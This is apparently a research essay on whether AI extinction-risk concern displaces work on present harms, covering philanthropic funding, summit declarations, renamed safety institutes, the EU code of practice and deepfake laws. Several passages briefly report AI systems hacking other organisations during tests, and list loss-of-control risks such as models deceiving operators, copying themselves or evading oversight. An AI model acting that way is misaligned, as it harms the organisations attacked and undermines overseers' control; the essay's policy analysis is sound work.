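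AlgorithmWatch therefore describes the figure too narrowly. Correcting this doesn't disprove an imbalance, though, because spending has since grown a great deal. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, the funder committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in August 2026 alone, more than the entire sum AlgorithmWatch complained about.

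Foundations that care about present harms have also made large pledges. On the day of Harris's speech, ten philanthropies responded to her call by announcing more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network announced Humanity AI, a coalition that pledged $500 million over five years.

| Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
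| Open Philanthropy, all AI safety | $336 million | 2017 to 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | 2024 |
| The same programmes | $351 million | 2025 |
| The same programmes | Over $1 billion expected | 2026 |
| Ten philanthropies, pledged on the day of Harris's speech | Over $200 million | None stated |
| Humanity AI, pledged | $500 million | Five years |

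Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. Pledges can also take time to turn into grants. Humanity AI had announced a little over $18 million in grants by May 2026, according to *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*, an article by Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software.

The wider totals are even more lopsided. The estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $570 million from AI safety funders in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund warns that the estimates are often best guesses and that some money appears twice, because one funder may give through another.

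The money in the two columns doesn't divide neatly between extinction and present harms, however. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, includes AI's effects on young people among its concerns. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include labelling requirements and liability laws, and the latter could help victims of deepfake abuse. In the other column, The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists Humanity AI's priorities as democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Perhaps only grants for personal security would help someone deal with a blackmailer. Philanthropic totals also leave out government spending on police, courts and victim support, which may matter far more to the woman in Harris's example.

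### Why totals show no displacement

The totals of $1 billion and $100 million don't show whether extinction has taken money from present harms, because they don't show what donors would have done otherwise. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million a year to groups that help people harmed by AI, and raises this to $12 million after a wave of publicity about extinction. Its accounts would show the same increase whether the publicity had reduced its giving or raised it. The publicity cost these groups $3 million if the foundation would otherwise have given $15 million, but brought them $4 million if it would otherwise have given $8 million.

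The donors are also mostly different. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, while Humanity AI depends on older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. If it stopped funding work on extinction, the money seems likelier to go to its other causes, such as global health, than to organisations that campaign against biased algorithms or fake nudes.

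Even those other causes need not have lost money. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by over 50 per cent in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Its AI safety commitments more than doubled that year, which left other causes with a smaller share of a larger total.

The Ford Foundation gave two critics' organisations more money per year after the extinction statement than before it. The Algorithmic Justice League received $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $570,000 over five years in 2021. Gebru's institute received $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three. But Ford may have planned the later grants before the statement appeared. Grants from one foundation to two famous organisations are also poor evidence about funding for a small victims' helpline unknown to large foundations.

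The funding claim is therefore untested. Funding is obviously imbalanced, and people who reject Bostrom's reasoning about future lives have good grounds to criticise that, but the imbalance doesn't show that money was diverted. Evidence of diversion would be a donor who moved money from work on present harms to work on extreme risks and gave extinction as the reason. It could also be a group of foundations whose support for victims fell, relative to similar foundations, after their trustees became interested in extreme risks.

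### Laws and agendas

Some attention is limited, as Richards and colleagues describe. A two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, so time spent on loss of control leaves less for deepfakes. The Bletchley summit left bias and misinformation mostly to other forums, so extreme risks did displace present harms at that venue. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, much as a climate summit concentrates on warming rather than habitat loss. This is a fair defence if the other forums adequately address those harms.

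AlgorithmWatch points to influence behind the scenes. Loi and colleagues note that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This shows that people worried about extreme risks had access to an important office. But Loi and colleagues do not name a bill or hearing on present harms that Heinrich would have pursued without the fellowship, which they would need to show that it drew his attention away from those harms.

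The Noema essay raises a more specific concern, that rules written with superintelligence in mind may get in the way of other rules. Its example is that limiting the open release of models could make AI harder to inspect and entrench monopolies. That may be a problem for people who study bias, but the same limit could help prevent deepfake abuse, because abusers rely heavily on open-weight image and video models that nobody can recall.

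Lawmakers have not ignored present harms, which refutes the strongest version of the legislative claim. The Californian bills dealt with deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as extreme risks. Nobody has tested whether legislatures would have acted sooner or more firmly without talk of extinction. Testing it would require comparing similar legislatures, or the same legislature over time.

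### Researchers who work apart

A field can run short of researchers as well as money and laws. If the best young researchers go into work on extinction, fewer are left to study discrimination or abuse. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separately safety and ethics researchers work. They use "safety" for research on powerful or deceptive systems and existential risk, and "ethics" for research on present harms and bias.

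The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Keyword lists and then a language model narrowed these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Papers that matched only safety keywords were counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed.

The result was 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller make little of this near tie, but it matters for the distraction claim, because at these conferences work on existential risk has not swamped work on present harms. (Three of the twelve specialise in ethics or safety, which affects the balance, and the count leaves out preprints and company reports.)

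Their headline result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one group. The figure is 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. These three figures are exactly consistent with a calculation that has only two groups of authors. Yet 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers count as mixed. These mixed authors must have been either left out of the calculation or assigned to one of the two groups, so the 83.1 per cent figure probably overstates how divided the field is. The division is still real, because only about 51 per cent of collaborations would stay within a group if authors in two such groups chose their partners at random.

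Other measures show a milder separation. Chains of at most five co-author links connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled at random. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the groups. But the figure is 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence is typical of co-author networks.

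None of this measures whether talk of extinction diverts attention or money from present harms. Two communities with separate conferences and funders may compete less for the same people and money than one community would. Separation could still hurt victims if engineers who know how to make a model refuse dangerous requests never meet the people who know how abusive partners behave. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as one of the tensions that keep the groups apart, and deliberately do not judge whether it is true.

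### Does talk of present harms distract from extinction?

If attention is finite, the effect should run in both directions, because a minister who spends an hour on fake nudes has one less hour for engineered pathogens. Richards and colleagues deny this. They write that prioritising existential risk may weaken efforts against known harms, but that "the converse is not true."

Their essay contains a possible reason for the asymmetry. Someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad can rank it above everything else, and nobody claims that a faulty health-plan algorithm is infinitely bad. But this concerns how people rank risks they are already thinking about. A vivid present scandal could still push a speculative danger out of the news, which seems at least as likely as the reverse. Solving a present problem may sometimes also reduce extreme risks, as they argue, but that depends on the problem.

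Some campaigners who worry about extreme risks have concluded that they should talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed. A rise in general concern about AI also doesn't show whether people become more or less worried about extinction.

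Expert opinion shows no sign that concern about extinction or concern about present harms has displaced the other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent choosing them, followed by centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Dangerous capabilities in AI systems got 21.6 per cent. Random choice would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so participants picked even the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict. The study recorded opinion at one time, so it can't show whether growing concern about one risk has reduced concern about another.

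The reverse claim, that talk of present harms draws attention away from extinction, is untested, though a first test would be easy. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, and they also asked its members about existential risks. They chart those ratings but don't estimate the effect. Their data are public, so another researcher could calculate it without recruiting new participants.

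## How governments have defined AI safety since 2023

Governments have to define AI safety to set agendas for summits and remits for institutes. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, wanted a definition that covered the full spectrum of risk. Since 2023, bias and discrimination have become less prominent in most official texts. Sexual deepfakes have kept their place somewhat better, usually as a crime or child protection issue.

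### Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, the day of Harris's speech, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The governments recognise that human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and several other matters need attention, and call all of them "critically important". The next paragraph covers "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which are misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and disinformation that frontier systems may amplify. The agenda for joint work, near the end of the text, covers only frontier risk.

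Harris's deepfake example fits badly into this scheme. The nearest passage mentions "unforeseen risks" from the ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content. Sexual deepfakes were already a known risk by then, and they do harm even when they deceive nobody.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not use the word "existential". The governments that signed it may have preferred "catastrophic" because it does not commit them to a view on extinction, but the declaration does not explain the choice.

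British ministers and officials used the vocabulary of existential risk more freely in their own papers. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote in her foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, that she hoped to capture "the existential upsides of AI". The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust that would permanently deny future generations the technology's benefits. This closely resembles Bostrom's idea of a permanent loss of potential, except that here the loss would come from using too little AI.

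### Seoul, Paris, New Delhi and after

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU described AI safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. A larger group of ministers gave examples of severe risk, such as models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised to research societal risks and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, but did not promise thresholds for those harms.

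France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which covered access, jobs and energy as well as trust and safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Britain complained that the text did too little on national security and, according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, that it lacked "practical clarity".

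India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion" and to whether institutions are ready. He also wanted fair access to computing power and data. This agenda is broader than Bletchley's, but the concerns it adds have little to do with Harris's four examples. More than 80 countries endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, Britain and China.

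By September 2026 leaders were again focusing on frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their AI systems had hacked other organisations during tests. On 21 September the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asks for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators and perhaps a new United Nations institution. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the signatories cited AI systems that had gone rogue and warnings from scientists and executives. Neither article mentions discrimination or sexual images.

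Two texts followed in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten companies backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which the companies agreed to some independent testing and to shutting systems down when things go wrong. At the Paris Peace Forum, the United Arab Emirates signed a separate Children First Declaration. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes its aim as protecting minors from untested AI models. Such models could include image generators that create fake nude images of classmates.

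### From Safety to Security in Britain

The British institute started with the broad remit that Sunak had promised. Its launch announcement, the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, confirmed that it would explore "all the risks". DSIT listed four areas for early testing:

- capabilities that could help criminals, hackers or people seeking weapons
- societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy
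- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, such as a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

Although this list is wide, sexual images do not appear in it.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

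Those two statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) argued in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the new name fitted priorities the team had "always focussed on". He may have been right about how the staff spent most of their time, but if he meant that bias had never been part of the job, he was wrong, because DSIT had promised to test for it. The AI Safety Institute had also based its early testing agenda on a government paper that named societal impacts as one of three main areas of risk. Fortune (2025) made a similar point about the institute's work on manipulation of public opinion.

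Kyle told Parliament that other programmes in his department would deal with discrimination. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for bias, and work on AI assurance, or ways of checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was still "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and found it unclear whether anyone still planned to address it, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. But he called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable", as UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports.

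That action included a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. Officials said its subjects would include fraud and the use of AI to make sexual images of children. Ministers had already announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making such images. Officials did not name sexual deepfakes of adults, but the team's brief covers "a range of crime", which could include a threat like the one in Harris's example.

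The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, says in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that the new scope keeps only harms with a clear perpetrator. That explanation fits fraud, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control, which Kyle explicitly kept when he warned Parliament of risks "from the models themselves". A clear-perpetrator test would also include an abusive partner's use of a fake nude.

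The AI Security Institute continued to study some social questions. Its later Frontier AI Trends Report lists human influence and societal resilience among the institute's research areas, alongside safeguards, alignment and control, but it does not list bias.

### The American institute loses the word "safety"

Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same London speech where she asked her questions about existential threats. In a fact sheet that day, the White House promised that the institute would test models for dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-made content.

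In July 2024 the institute published draft guidance for developers on preventing misuse. Its examples included biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images. An official AI safety body had listed deepfake abuse alongside bioweapons, much as Harris had asked, without calling it existential.

The Trump administration changed direction in stages. In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the US AI Safety Institute, had removed mentions of "AI safety", "AI fairness" and work on labelling synthetic content from its terms for outside research partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

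On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would work with companies on voluntary standards and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

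"Demonstrable" is an odd word for this list. Researchers have documented thousands of people who say they are victims of fake sexual images, while the evidence that AI helps anyone build a chemical weapon consists largely of tests. The criterion seems instead to be national security, since the department wanted evaluations of capabilities that might threaten it. The named examples include neither deepfakes nor loss of control, so the new remit did not favour people who fear extinction over people who fear deepfakes.

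Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article published by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). MacKenzie was right about model testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre lead evaluations of early versions of their systems, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, Trump asked companies for early access to their models, mainly to improve the country's cyber defences, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). But Carvao's description fits what happened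 to the promised guidance on discrimination.

### Deepfake abuse beside loss of control

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific report on AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it, but independent writers control the content, so its categories are not official policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by how they arise:

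| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; threats to human autonomy |

The report lists deepfake abuse under criminal activity, a heading at the same level as loss of control. It does not rank the two, and it warns that including a risk does not imply that the risk is likely or severe. It describes the evidence of harm from AI-generated media as robust, although nobody has good figures for how common these harms are. For loss of control, it concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. That conclusion relied on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not account for the summer's hacking incidents.

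Earlier editions covered more harms. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) included non-consensual deepfake pornography, privacy and environmental effects. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had a section titled "Harm to individuals through fake content". The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains in his foreword that the narrower scope followed extensive consultation and avoids duplicating other work, such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

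Deepfake abuse fits awkwardly in a report on frontier AI, since many abusers use small image models that anybody can download. The best argument for including it is that image quality has improved so fast that the problem keeps changing. The same argument could apply to discrimination, since chatbots now help employers choose staff. The separation of the two harms therefore seems to reflect a division of labour between expert bodies more than a judgement about which does more damage.

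*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for the 2026 edition carried by AAP, lists deepfakes as a headline finding. It cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in undressing women. The next item on the list is biological misuse.

### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. The Act's term covers loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups. Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups.

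Under the final code, a developer of one of the most capable general-purpose models must always assess four risks:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
2. loss of control
3. cyberattacks
4. harmful manipulation.

A developer must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An appendix gives examples to consider, among them discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A developer that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of this kind need not assess it further. The code therefore covers deepfake abuse and discrimination, but it gives companies much more discretion over them than over bioweapons.

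In the first draft of the code, in November 2024, the experts included large-scale discrimination in their main list of systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved it to the list of risks for developers to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that assessing threats to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. They thought a code should not narrow a law that legislators had agreed. Civil society groups made the same objection.

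The dispute is over the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate as well as an advanced one can, so discrimination arguably isn't specific to them. The same argument applies to fake nudes. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's introductory recitals list harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider, so legislators evidently expected these models to cause some discrimination on a large scale. Other parts of the Act deal directly with hiring, credit and policing systems, which is a reason not to regulate those systems twice, but that reason doesn't apply to a general chatbot that gives millions of people biased advice.

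### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord's wording. The companies will monitor "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and make sure their models do not hack other systems. Neither the quoted passages nor the description of the accord's four layers in Business Standard's *US AI accord* mentions deepfakes, discrimination, privacy or children. "Areas like" leaves the list open, so an auditor could ask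 about sexual images, but a company could reasonably answer that it never promised to monitor them.

The companies also committed to making sure their technology "behaves as intended". This commitment applies more clearly to a model that escapes from a test than to xAI's Grok, which produced bikini pictures when users asked for them.

The same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to Business Standard, officials had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition. The new name matters less to victims of deepfake abuse than whether the definition will cover an ordinary image generator.

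### What this means for advising governments

People who advise governments have two practical reasons to care how broadly AI safety is defined. A broad definition may bring in allies, including civil society groups with a claim to be consulted. It may also reduce support for the field by tying AI safety to political fights over bias and speech. Officials' statements provide some evidence about both effects, but it isn't conclusive.

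The table compares how deepfake abuse and bias have fared:

| Text or body | Deepfake abuse | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Only as "deceptive content" | Named in general terms |
| British institute, 2023 | Not named | Named for testing |
| British institute since February 2025 | Sexual images of children | Left to other programmes |
| American institute, 2023 to 2024 | Named in draft guidance | Guidance promised |
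| American centre since June 2025 | Not named | Not named |
| International report, 2026 | Included | Dropped |
| EU code, 2025 | Example to consider | Example to consider |

There is some evidence that a broad definition of AI safety attracts allies. In 2023 DSIT wrote that the British institute's work on societal impacts would build on that of the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Turing Institute and several university programmes. After the British institute's name changed, the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised its scope from outside. This suggests that the wider remit had given such groups a stronger claim to be heard, although no official said so. But the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* even after its scope had shrunk, so a narrow document can have a broad range of readers. In Brussels, civil society groups had a formal role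 in drafting the code but lost the argument about discrimination.

The number of countries that sign a text is a poor measure of whether governments prefer a broad or narrow definition of AI safety. The broad Paris statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, but the United States and Britain, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign it. A year later both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, where the agenda was at least as broad. The United States, Britain and China did not endorse the narrow call of September 2026. Hosts also invite different countries, and governments have many reasons for signing or refusing.

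The political problem is clearer in what officials said. Lutnick complained of censorship. The British government mentioned bias and freedom of speech in the same phrase when it listed what the institute would not do, and Kyle told Parliament that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He seems not to have wanted a technical body to look like a judge of contested opinions. The Center for AI Policy thinks some people had come to believe that "AI safety" included emotional harm, which it calls a highly partisan issue.

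None of these officials blamed campaigners for defining safety too broadly, so it is an inference that the broad definition led to the institutes' renaming. Other explanations are at least as good. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration would probably have remade the American institute however it defined safety. In Britain, the government wanted economic growth from AI and announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) justified the change by saying that it met public expectations of such a body.

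"Safety" has since returned to official use. The companies in the White House accord promised to improve "the safety of their systems", and the Paris call has the word in its title. Both texts came after AI agents had hacked real organisations, and press accounts of the texts do not mention bias. This would make sense if politicians had disliked the word mainly for its association with speech and discrimination, but also if the hacking had simply frightened them.

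Bias has caused more of this trouble than deepfake abuse has. Trump signed a law against non-consensual intimate images on 19 May 2025, fifteen days before Lutnick's announcement. Britain's broad 2023 plan did not mention sexual images, while its narrower 2025 remit put sexual images of children near the top. An adviser who wants to help victims may therefore achieve more by proposing a specific task than by arguing for a broad definition. For example, Britain's criminal misuse team could test whether popular image models will make fake nude images of a real adult. Officials who avoid talking about bias could accept that as work on crime.

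This advice is much less useful to Robert Williams or the family of Gene Lokken. If campaigners against deepfakes separate their cause from discrimination because ministers dislike the topic, people harmed by faulty facial recognition or insurance software lose allies. Kyle replied that other programmes would address bias. The two he named support new remedies and responsible adoption, which is different from having government scientists test the most advanced models for discrimination, as DSIT had planned in 2023.

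## Laws on deepfake abuse and laws on catastrophic AI risk

Legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have dealt with deepfake abuse mostly through criminal law and rules for websites and apps. Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models came separately. The main measures against deepfake abuse are:

| Measure | What it does | Whom it binds | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
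| Take It Down Act, criminal part (US) | Forbids publishing intimate images without consent, or threatening to, including realistic fakes | Anyone who publishes or threatens | In force since 19 May 2025 |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty (US) | Requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Sites and apps that host users' content | In force since 19 May 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act (US bill) | Would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | People who make, share or solicit them | Passed the Senate in January 2026 |
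| Intimate image offences (England and Wales) | Forbid sharing, threatening to share, or creating fake intimate images without consent | Individuals | Sharing since January 2024, creating since February 2026 |
| Ban on nudification tools (Britain) | Targets tools designed to undress people in photos | Suppliers | Ministers announced it in December 2025 |
| New prohibitions in the EU AI Act | Ban AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | Suppliers and professional users | Apply since 2 December 2026 |

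### Threats and takedowns in the United States

The threat in Harris's example is now a federal crime in the United States, even if the partner never shares the image. Under the Take It Down Act, anyone who threatens to publish a fake intimate image of an adult in order to intimidate, coerce or extort can go to prison for up to 18 months, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect*. The maximum for publishing the image is two years.

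Publication is a crime only if it meets several conditions, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). The person must publish the image knowingly and without the victim's consent, and must either cause harm or intend to. What the image shows must not be a matter of public concern or something the victim voluntarily exposed in public. A fake must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable viewer.

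Many of Grok's pictures would probably fall outside this offence. An ordinary swimsuit photo is unlikely to count as an intimate depiction, so a fake one probably wouldn't either. Nobody knows how many of the millions of sexualised images would meet the federal definition. The realism test matters less, provided courts apply it to the picture and ignore the Grok account's name beside it.

To have an image removed, a victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and where to find it, states her good-faith belief that it is non-consensual, and gives her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites as soon as the duty took effect. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE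 IT DOWN Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $53,088 per violation.

A victim has to find an image before she can report it, and AI can generate many more images within the 48-hour deadline. The New York Times conservatively estimated that Grok posted about 400,000 sexualised images of women every 48 hours.

According to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked platforms to consider doing more than the act requires. He suggested hashing, which gives an image a digital fingerprint so that a platform can recognise it if someone uploads it again. Hashing works well against copies but not against a newly generated image of the same person, which has a different fingerprint.

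The DEFIANCE Act would let victims claim $150,000 from the people responsible, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate first passed it in 2024 and passed it again in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, after which it still needed House approval. A right to sue is most useful to a victim who knows who made the image and whose abuser can pay.

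### Britain and the making of images

In England and Wales, the offence of sharing intimate images covers threats to share them, as well as pictures that only appear to show the victim. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Someone who requests such an image from a chatbot can therefore commit an offence even without sharing the result. The definition of "intimate" includes people shown only in their underwear, so it fits what Grok did better than the American definition does, though it is arguable whether it covers people in bikinis.

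In December 2025 ministers announced a ban on nudification tools, and in January they chose to introduce it through the Crime and Policing Bill. They said the ban would target tools *designed* to make non-consensual intimate images. That description fits an app whose only function is to undress people, but perhaps not Grok, which also writes code and answers questions.

### The EU bans the systems themselves

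The European ban covers general chatbots too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), meant mainly to simplify the rules for business, added the ban to the AI Act. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), it covers realistic images, videos and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The person's consent must be explicit and specific, so general permission to use a photo is not enough. A second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material.

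Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes three ways to break the rules:

- putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such material
- putting one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it
- using a system to make it.

The second of these matters most for companies like xAI, because a company can break it without wanting anyone to make fake nudes. According to *EU tvrdě zaklekla na svlékací aplikace*, on the Czech site Cnews.cz, the ban applies to systems that repeatedly produce such images without major modification and lack adequate safeguards. A developer therefore has to think about undressing requests before release.

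The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for weak safeguards against non-consensual AI-generated nudes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Act's maximum fine for developers who neglect their duties on systemic risks, such as bioweapons, is lower, at €15 million or 3 per cent.

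The ban still has gaps. Much of what Grok posted may be as lawful under it as under the American rule, because an image of a woman in an opaque bikini does not show her intimate parts. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027, so it could still clarify what the ban covers.

An abusive partner may also escape the ban, since the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Criminal law would then have to cover his conduct, and a separate EU directive requires member states by June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes or threatening to share them.

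The ban is also hard to enforce for open-weight models. If a model can make fake nudes only after substantial retraining, its original developer may not be liable. The person who retrains it and uploads the result would be breaking the ban, but many uploaders are anonymous or live outside the EU.

Some critics object to the burden on victims. According to *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), on the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy, the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz argues that requiring an identifiable victim makes protection harder to get. The researcher Silvia Semenzin would make whoever creates or shares the image prove that the person consented. This would be hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, but it is more reasonable as a rule for companies, which could refuse to make nude images of anyone whose consent they had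 not checked.

### The investigations of Grok

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later, according to Mann (2026), *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. The Online Safety Act already required X to assess the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service, and to take steps to prevent people in Britain from seeing non-consensual intimate images. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to have a site blocked.

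By mid-October Ofcom had not ruled on whether X had complied with the act. In an update that month, it said it had finished gathering evidence and would now decide. If it suspects a breach, it must publish a provisional view and let X respond before it rules. The investigation never included the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how the act covers chatbots.

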